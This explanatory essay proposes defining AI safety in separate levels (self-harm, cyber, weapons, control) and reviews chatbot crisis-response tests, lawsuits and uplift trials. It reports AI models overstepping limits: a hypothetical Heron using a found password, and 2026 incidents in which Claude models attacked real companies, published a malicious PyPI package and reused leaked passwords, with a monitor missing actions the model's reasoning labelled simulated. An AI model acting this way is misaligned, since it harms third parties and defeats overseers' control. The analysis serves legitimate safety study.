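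Levels also prevent one test from substituting for another. A clinician who reads a thousand conversations with distressed users does not learn whether the model can find a flaw in a bank's software. A company therefore could not advertise a pass at one level as proof of general safety, and would have to name the model version, the level and the test. Fearnley and Habli ask everyone to state which conception of safety they are using, and under this definition a company would have to do so to make a safety claim.

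### An imagined release

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Heron, both as a chatbot and as an agent that writes and runs programs. The numbers in this example are invented.

At the self-harm level, clinicians score 10,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis and find 30 that contain a dangerous reply. The regulator allows 10, or one in 1,000, so Heron fails. The company adds a program that detects signs of crisis and changes the reply. In a second trial, six conversations contain a dangerous reply, and Heron passes. The clinicians also check that the new program does not turn away people who ask for help.

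At the cyber level, 80 testers try to break into a copy of a corporate network. Eight of the 40 who use only existing tools succeed, compared with 22 of the 40 who also have Heron, a ratio of 2.75. The cybersecurity agency allows a ratio of up to 1.5. The company adds a filter that blocks requests for attacks, and in a new trial nine of 40 succeed with Heron's help. This lowers the ratio to about 1.1, so the filtered version passes. The unfiltered model is as capable as before, so the result would not apply if someone stole it.

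At the weapons level, novices plan harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Specialists find that the novices' plans are no better with Heron than with search engines and older models, so Heron passes this level without new safeguards.

At the control level, the testing institute gives Heron 500 programming tasks that it cannot complete within its permissions. The correct response is to stop and report the problem. Heron exceeds its permissions in 15 tasks, for example by using a password it found in a file. The company's monitoring stops 12 of these attempts but misses three serious ones, and since the threshold is zero, Heron fails.

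The company can still release Heron as a chatbot that cannot run programs or reach other systems, and hold back the agent until it passes. With a single verdict, the company would have to either wrongly call the agent safe or hold back a chatbot that meets every threshold that applies to it. If engineers then retrain Heron to respect its permissions, they have to repeat the other three tests, because the new training might also change how it answers someone in distress.

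Heron might still rank women's job applications below men's or reveal personal details from its training data, and none of the four tests would detect either fault.

### What other classifications include

Two published classifications show how much the four levels leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The MIT repository uses two taxonomies. Its domain taxonomy groups risks by their effects into seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system was deployed.

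| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | MIT repository's domains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm level | Mostly malfunctions, which include misleading advice | Mostly human-computer interaction |
| Cyber level | Malicious use | Malicious actors |
| Weapons level | Malicious use | Malicious actors |
| Control level | Malfunctions | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| In none of the four levels | Fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images; manipulation of beliefs; other unreliable behaviour; effects on jobs and on human autonomy | Discrimination; privacy; misinformation; socioeconomic and environmental harm |

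The 2026 edition of the international report is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves wider effects to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently from the report, using the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models rather than for the effects of widespread use. Help with a biological weapon could therefore be malicious use in the report and a systemic risk under the Act.

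The four levels omit bias and privacy, which is a serious objection because these harms are common. Across five of MIT's domains, the AI Incident Database lists 283 incidents of malicious use, 261 of system failures, 219 of discrimination and toxicity, 109 of misinformation and 76 involving privacy and security. Discrimination and privacy together make up 31% of these 948 incidents. The figure is approximate because software sorted the incidents, and Hoffmann notes that the database relies on journalists and so includes too many attention-grabbing cases. She also finds that harm so far has had little to do with how capable a model is. The sepsis model would pass all four levels, since it cannot hold a conversation, write an attack or act by itself.

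A defender of levels can add one for discrimination and one for privacy. For discrimination, the harm is an unfair refusal of a job, loan or benefit, the test compares error rates between groups, and many countries already have an equality regulator. For privacy, testers can try to extract personal data from the model, and a data-protection authority can set the limit. Both harms fit the six parts at least as well as loss of control does. A four-level scheme without them may suit a body concerned with frontier models, but it is too narrow to define the whole field.

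A definition in levels would leave out some harms. No test of a model before release can predict how many people will lose their jobs because of it, so a level for unemployment would have no usable threshold. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a framework for India, similarly counts a risk as a safety risk only if a new version of the AI system could conceivably reduce it. By this rule caste bias is a safety risk, and so are malicious deepfakes, since a new version could have better safeguards. Job losses and digital addiction are not, although Aggarwal and colleagues think such risks may be among the gravest that AI poses. A real disadvantage of levels is that any definition that requires a test will favour harms that people know how to measure.

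### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. It started checking after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, among records that the first review had missed.

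In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave it to them. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, so it tried to get money for a phone number and, when that failed, found a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked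 passwords to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

These incidents belong at the cyber level by their effect, because the victims suffered unauthorised access to their computers. They also belong at the control level by their cause, since the models acted against systems that nobody had authorised them to touch. The cyber level's test would not have given a warning, because it measures uplift to a human attacker. Nobody at Anthropic wanted to attack these companies, and according to the July report, the models used basic techniques that many attackers already know, such as exploiting weak passwords.

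Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. By 9 September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on their written reasoning.

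Anthropic's researchers reached the new conclusion mainly by reviewing the models' actions and written reasoning. They also restarted runs partway through and altered the evidence. Mythos 5 usually continued its attack even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

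The incidents crossed the table's threshold for the control level, which is a serious breach that monitoring fails to stop. The earliest went unnoticed for about seven months. The models were arguably doing as they were told, since the exercise was to break into something, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide evidence. The incidents therefore fall well short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it, in which there is no clear path to regaining control. But the misconfiguration cannot explain everything, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

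Critics of rigid categories could cite this case. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) against casually assigning one problem to "the bias side" and another to "the content side". Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, distinguishes safety from security by whether there is an attacker, but calls the lines "somewhat blurry". Hoffmann accepts that several of her mechanisms can operate at once. If each incident had to be assigned to only one level, the choice would be partly arbitrary, and a developer could choose the less embarrassing one.

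The remedy is to record an incident at every level it affects, using its effect to decide who needs help and its cause to decide what the developer has to repair. In this case, a cybersecurity agency would make sure that the victims knew about the intrusions, which the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed. MIT's pair of taxonomies already records what a risk does separately from where it comes from. However, the totals for the levels overlap, so adding them up does not give the number of incidents.

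A company that recorded only the effect of these incidents, at the cyber level, would have repaired its filters and left faults in its monitoring and training. Anthropic found that the anti-hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents, but it switches such filters off to measure what a model can do. A monitor of the kind it uses internally would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic also now regrets leaving certain exercises in respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's training, which it did partly because staff found the version without them more usable. In a simulated repeat of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of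 the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

### Competition for the same staff

Defining safety in levels answers part of Albergotti's objection that the whole field is too broad for any one agency or profession, because each level has its own responsible body. The clinicians who score conversations would not be testing for pathogens anyway, and a health regulator does not need to understand computer networks.

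The cyber and control levels do compete for staff, however. Both need people who can build a sealed network, run an AI agent inside it and work out from the records what it did. A problem at the control level also halted work at the cyber level when Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious runs. Automation can do some of the work. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million records for others and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, far more than any staff could read. But a company that uses its own model for this has to trust it, and the control level exists to check whether the model can be trusted.

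Defining AI safety in levels would not create more money, which is scarce at every level. It could worsen the shortage if each body demanded its own full set of tests from a small developer. The World Internet Conference's distinction by urgency suggests one way to spread the work, with weapons specialists busiest before a release and the people who monitor conversations busiest after it. Levels also make neglect easier to see. A company with one large "safety team" can have nobody responsible for self-harm, and that gap would show up as a missing result if the company had to publish one for each level.

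## The self-harm level: how chatbots answer people at risk

A chatbot can fail a person in crisis by giving help it should withhold or by withholding help it should give. Tests at the self-harm level have to catch both mistakes, and a developer that reduces one can easily increase the other. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach the national crisis line.)

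### What can go wrong

People do not always tell a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle high-risk conversations, notes that the danger may emerge gradually, through remarks about hopelessness, isolation or fear. A model that reacts only to explicit statements will miss it. A model can also recognise the danger and still provide information that makes self-harm easier, or encourage the user's despair because it tends to agree with users.

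Some failures appear only after many messages. Vowels and colleagues use the term "conversational drift" for an acceptable exchange that becomes unsafe because the model never returns to an ambiguous remark, or keeps offering the same reassurance while the risk rises. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations.

Excessive caution can do harm too. Someone who wants to talk about a bad week, or to learn how to support a suicidal friend, may get only a refusal and a phone number, and stop asking. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which chatbots assessed military veterans. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, regardless of urgency. Yet the chatbots as a group rated the most acute cases as less serious than clinicians did.

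### Tests with single questions

In the simplest tests, researchers ask a chatbot one question and examine the reply. In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, and his colleagues used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, according to HealthDay (2025). The repetition matters because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers checked how many of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly.

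ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that they were inconsistent on questions in the middle of the range. The review found that chatbots in other studies also performed reasonably at the extremes and failed in between. These failures are worrying because people whose risk is unclear are the ones who most need careful questions.

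However, a direct answer can be better than a refusal, and the study's measure does not show whether a reply was kind or accurate, or whether it led the person towards help. The study also used single questions without any earlier conversation, and the same words are more alarming from someone who described a plan an hour earlier. The models it tested were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were old by late 2026.

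*Beyond Simulations* reused the 30 questions to compare Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, with three GPT models. It added 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. After a chatbot replied to one of these prompts, the researchers gave a short, innocent-sounding reason for asking and recorded whether the next reply was harmful. This tests whether a safeguard fails under slight pressure, though each conversation still includes only two user messages.

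### Tests with long conversations

Newer tests use one AI model to play a patient and another to respond. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested models from three providers in 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns, all about suicide. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in 125 configurations, varying the instructions a model received and how much it reasoned before replying. They used 200 imaginary patients, of whom 160 were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes in combination, and 40 were at no such risk. Each conversation lasted up to 20 turns.

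| Test | Models | Material | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND study | Three chatbots | 30 questions at five levels of risk, each asked 100 times | One question |
| *Beyond Simulations* | Ash and three GPT models | The same 30 questions, plus 30 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and substance use | One question, with a follow-up for the added prompts |
| Bentley and colleagues | Models from three providers | 90 simulated conversations about suicide | 20 turns |
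| Vowels and colleagues | 33 models in 125 configurations | 200 simulated patients, 160 of them at risk | Up to 20 turns |

Most models did well. Clinical judgement scores averaged 99.8 out of 100. Scores for risk exploration (finding out how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person) varied more, averaging 79.9 and ranging from 22.1 to 93.1. A weak model could therefore sound sympathetic without learning how much danger the person was in. On a combined measure of the two skills, model configurations scored between 52.4 and 96.1, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. The average overall score was only 0.43 points lower for patients at imminent risk than for those at low risk.

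Two plausible remedies did not reliably help. Telling models to behave like a therapist raised the combined score in 24 matched comparisons and lowered it in 37, although some of the weakest models improved a lot. Having models reason more before each reply raised the score in 9 comparisons and lowered it in 21.

A score of 96 averages many aspects of a model's replies, so it does not mean that 4% of conversations were dangerous. A regulator like the one in the invented Heron example, which allowed one dangerous reply in 1,000 conversations, could not use the score to decide whether a model passes. The number of conversations is also too small. Suppose a model gave no dangerous reply to any of the 160 patients at risk. If the conversations were independent and representative, its true failure rate *r* could still be as high as about 1.9% at the usual 95% confidence level (the solution of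 (1 − *r*)^160 = 0.05). To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

The simulated patients may also differ from real ones. Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated patients' language with that in 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But those conversations came from studies that had excluded users at risk, so the comparison covered only patients at no risk and cannot show that the simulated suicidal patients were realistic. The researchers also tested the models only in English and directly, without the memory, filters and links to local services that a finished app may have. They did not measure whether anyone sought help or felt better afterwards.

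### Who judges the answers

Clinicians have time to read only a limited number of transcripts, so the larger tests use an AI model as the judge and check it against clinicians. For *K-Bench*, six clinicians, some of them still in training, rated 151 transcripts, with at least three ratings for each. They agreed on 89.4% of the items they compared, but on only 65.7% when they rated the severity of suicide risk. Most disagreements about severity were between neighbouring grades, particularly "high" and "imminent". GPT-4o then judged the same transcripts and matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items.

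Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than individual clinicians. The comparison favors the judge, because a consensus evens out differences between clinicians, and any one clinician would probably agree with the consensus more often than with a colleague. Overall agreement can also be high because failures are rare. If 99 of every 100 replies deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with the clinicians 99% of the time and catches no dangerous replies. For a safety threshold, the share of dangerous replies that the judge catches matters much more than overall agreement.

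There is also some evidence that language models are lenient judges. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, gave three chatbots an established test that involves rating possible replies to suicidal people. All three rated the replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review, lists their scores, with lower numbers meaning closer agreement with the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental-health professionals. GPT-4o scored 45.7, about the same as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about the same as untrained school staff. The detailed marking scheme in *K-Bench* probably makes GPT-4o a stricter judge, but GPT-4o also played the patients, so its quirks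 could affect both the patients' messages and the marking.

Vowels and colleagues keep their patients' scripts and the transcripts private so that developers can't train models to pass the test, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Two of the researchers worked at Kivira Health at the time, and one has since joined OpenAI, whose models the test ranks. None of this shows that the rankings are biased, but a regulator that relied on them would want its own clinicians to inspect some of the transcripts.

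### How many people have these conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can make a large difference. A rate of 0.10% would mean 800,000 people, and 0.20% would mean 1.6 million. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total, because many of the same people may return.

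OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This rate counts messages rather than people and includes implicit signs, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

Neither estimate is evidence that ChatGPT caused anyone's suicidal thoughts. Many people have such thoughts before they open a chatbot, and some open it because of them. A far larger share of crisis line callers than of ChatGPT users are suicidal, but that doesn't mean crisis lines make people suicidal. The 1.2 million figure is consistent with a chatbot that helped most of these people, harmed most of them, or made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar people who did and did not use a chatbot, or randomly assign different safeguards and compare the results. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead, because people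 who are already lonely or distressed may use chatbots more.

The estimate does measure exposure, the first number in an engineer's calculation of risk. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation, and one conversation in 1,000 contained a dangerous reply, there would be 1,200 dangerous replies a week. The number of injuries would depend on how many people acted on those replies, which is unknown.

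### The court cases

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, claiming wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes an allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve. Its admission about long conversations appeared in that post and concerned the product in general, not Raine's death.

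Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. A court has since grouped the Californian cases in San Francisco because they share questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families. Grouping the cases was not a judgement on who is right. In June 2026 the group had 12 cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

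Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 cases by 1 December 2026. One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), that the conversations convinced his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

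The central legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI had been careless. They argue that the defects are design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict liability and leave the families with claims such as negligence. In either case, a court would have to decide whether the chatbot contributed to each death, and the transcripts alone may not be enough to show that.

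A chatbot's replies to one person can also endanger others. The estate of a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate's case may continue alongside a separate one brought for his mother's estate. That ruling and the order grouping the Californian cases are procedural, and neither establishes that ChatGPT caused a death.

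On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, among them Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight attorneys general mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. The dangers they allege include encouragement of suicide, bad medical advice, the collection of children's data, and agents that commit computer crimes, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The attorneys general put harms from the self-harm and control levels into the same complaints because OpenAI's general assurances of safety would cover both.

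### AI safety, product safety or medicine

Some researchers and officials would leave this level to doctors and consumer regulators. That position is hard to defend on severity alone, since death is a severe harm under any engineering account of safety, and only the strong form of the catastrophic definition would exclude these deaths.

The methods are also largely the same as at the other levels. Developers train a model to respond differently, test it in simulated situations and run a second program to detect danger, whether a suicide or a request for help with a weapon. The *K-Bench* results are a further reason to involve the people who build the models. A company that builds an app on someone else's model can't rely on better instructions to correct it. In the tests, instructions meant to improve the model lowered its score more often than they raised it, so some faults have to be fixed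 in the model itself.

Accountants and epidemiologists both use statistics, though, and that doesn't put them in the same profession. The hardest judgements at this level are clinical, such as whether a vague remark signals imminent danger, and clinicians disagreed about the severity of suicide risk in about a third of comparisons. Many of the remedies are clinical too. Vowels and colleagues point out that therapists and health services can start emergency procedures, hand a patient over to someone else and follow up. A general-purpose chatbot usually cannot check who or where a user is, or confirm that help arrived. Letting it call for help would raise questions about consent, privacy and false alarms that AI researchers are not specially trained to answer.

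Classifying self-harm as an AI safety issue would change what developers must do. The team that can delay a release over cyberattack risks could also delay it over dangerous replies to people in crisis, and would have to test those replies again whenever the model changes. A company whose safety framework covers only harms that kill thousands of people or more would have to add a separate threshold for self-harm. Government AI institutes might also test for self-harm, although they would need to hire clinicians.

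If chatbot replies to people at risk of self-harm are treated as a product safety problem, the regulator judges the finished app, including the filters and memory that a test of the model alone leaves out. The regulator can demand a redesign, and injured people can seek compensation. Lawmakers can also write rules for one type of product, as California did for companion chatbots in SB 243. Treating the problem as medicine would require evidence about patients, such as whether people who used the chatbot sought help or attempted suicide, rather than scores for the quality of its replies. But a medical regulator may have no authority over a general-purpose chatbot that its developer does not sell as a treatment, even if people use it as one.

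The stronger case is for including self-harm in AI safety while leaving clinical decisions to clinicians. The developer would run the tests, because only the developer can retrain the model and hold back a release. A health or consumer regulator would decide which replies count as dangerous and how many are acceptable, and would check the finished app.

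## The cyber and weapons levels: measuring uplift

Clinicians can judge a chatbot's reply to a person in crisis by reading it, but instructions for a cyberattack or weapon do no harm until someone acts on them, and that person might have succeeded without the model. Testers therefore try to measure uplift, which in its simplest form is the share of people who succeed at a task with AI minus the share of similar people who succeed with the other tools available.

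*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that safety researchers usually use "uplift" to mean an increase in ability that could create or worsen a risk, while researchers who study human performance use it to mean any measurable gain. The paper avoids the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift as defined here can be zero or negative, for instance when a model's confident but wrong advice misleads a beginner.

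### The arithmetic

In the invented Heron test at the cyber level, access to the model raised the testers' success rate from 20% to 55%, an uplift of 35 percentage points. The agency in that example looked instead at the ratio of the two rates, which was 2.75.

The difference and the ratio can rank models in opposite orders. A model that raises success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 has a ratio of 5 but a difference of 0.4 percentage points. A model that raises success from 50% to 90% has a ratio of 1.8 and a difference of 40 points. If 1,000 people tried each task, the first model would add four successes and the second 400. Estimating harm therefore requires the difference, though studies often report the ratio.

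With only 40 people in each group, chance could also affect the results. The usual 95% interval for Heron runs from about 15 to 55 points for the difference, and from 1.4 to 5.4 for the ratio. The filtered version passed with a ratio of about 1.1, but the interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.6, so the true ratio could be well over the agency's limit of 1.5. To get the top of the interval below 1.5, the agency would need about 190 people in each group, even if the two groups did equally well.

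The choice of comparison group can affect the result more than chance does. Suppose the agency had also tested 40 people with only books, and 40 with the existing tools plus an older AI model that anyone can download.

| Tools of the comparison group | Success without Heron | Success with unfiltered Heron | Difference | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books only | 2 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 50 points | 11 (2.8 to 44) |
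| Existing tools without AI | 8 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 35 points | 2.75 (1.4 to 5.4) |
| Existing tools and an older free model | 16 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 15 points | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.2) |

The same model, unfiltered Heron, fails the first two comparisons and passes the third. The third comparison is the right one for estimating how much Heron's release would help attackers today. The second is better for estimating how much AI as a whole has helped them.

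Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are improving quickly enough to make this choice important. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind the best closed models at offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model released in October by the Chinese company Moonshot AI roughly matched a June model from Anthropic on three simulated networks.

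A developer that always compares its new model with the latest free one may find little uplift each time, while attackers get steadily better help. Four releases, each with a ratio of 1.4 over the one before, would all pass a limit of 1.5, but together they would raise a success rate of 10% to about 38%. A regulator could prevent this by also keeping a fixed comparison, such as the tools available in a particular year.

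### Knowledge questions and expert red-teaming

The easiest evidence to gather comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Scale AI published a recent example, DualChem, in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISSI, NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says it is meant to help government agencies determine the risks of AI models in chemistry. Developers can repeat a benchmark on every new model, which is impractical with a trial that takes months. But the methods are immature. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide to such tests, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

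Benchmarks also test the model without a user. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write many biology benchmarks in technical language, yet readers use the scores to judge how much a model could help a novice. Novices may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. Most of these benchmarks test factual knowledge and short computer tasks, so they cannot show whether someone could carry out a procedure by hand.

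In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how dangerous its help would be. They can follow up on vague answers and may discover abilities that no benchmark covers. However, a specialist can easily correct a model's mistakes, so a model that seems useful to a virologist might be useless to a beginner. Without a comparison group, the specialists also have to guess what a beginner could have found with a search engine.

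### Tests of models that work alone

In automated task tests, the model attempts the whole job by itself. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

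GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. The model's exact success rate is uncertain but clearly high, since a true rate of 78% would give it only about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. Conditions were easier than in a real attack because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

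Strictly, this test measures capability, not uplift, since no person took part. But if a model can do the whole job, a person only has to start it and leave it running. A novice with an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra should do at least as well on Zero Energy as the model did alone, while a novice without AI would presumably have almost no chance. For this kind of task, a human trial would add little to the automated test.

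Weaker models still depend on their users. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a controlled study of penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 people by similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent, Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member could not use any language model. Two security experts independently rated the severity of the 128 weaknesses that participants reported, and a third reviewed their disagreements. When the researchers ran the same AI agent by itself on the same network with the same budget, it failed to get into any internal machines.

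The contrast with Zero Energy is less surprising given that both the models and the networks were different. It still shows that an automated test can miss uplift as well as exaggerate it, because a model that makes no progress alone might help a person who can step in when it gets stuck.

Skill with AI may partly replace skill in hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied a contest in which entrants solved security puzzles. Of those who reported little experience of such contests but a lot of expertise in AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither, 85% solved one challenge or none. But entrants were not randomly assigned to these groups, and someone with expertise in AI is probably also a good programmer, which would help with or without a chatbot.

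### Trials with people

Controlled human trials measure uplift most directly, because they randomly assign who gets the AI. They are slow and expensive, and most have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. These are some of the biological ones.

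| Year | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 red-team cells | AI and the web, or the web alone | No significant uplift |
| 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 and the web | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Tasks on a computer | Accuracy 4.16 times as high with AI |

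The last of these, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices several biology benchmarks and two longer exercises, with or without AI. In one of the longer exercises, the researchers gave everyone the published paper the task was based on. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the measured uplift, since AI can help find the right paper. The study still found a large uplift, but all of its tasks were done on a computer.

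Hong and colleagues studied the question in a real laboratory, in the largest public trial of its kind. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

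Participants then worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the study, had no authority over the design, though the researchers consulted it.

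Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, so the uplift was −1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference was not significant. None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either, although the AI group did better in four of the five.

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success was slightly larger and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than its significance suggests, because it is one favourable result among several tasks and excludes people who dropped out. More convincingly, the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate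 steps that the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and concluded that the benefit was modest.

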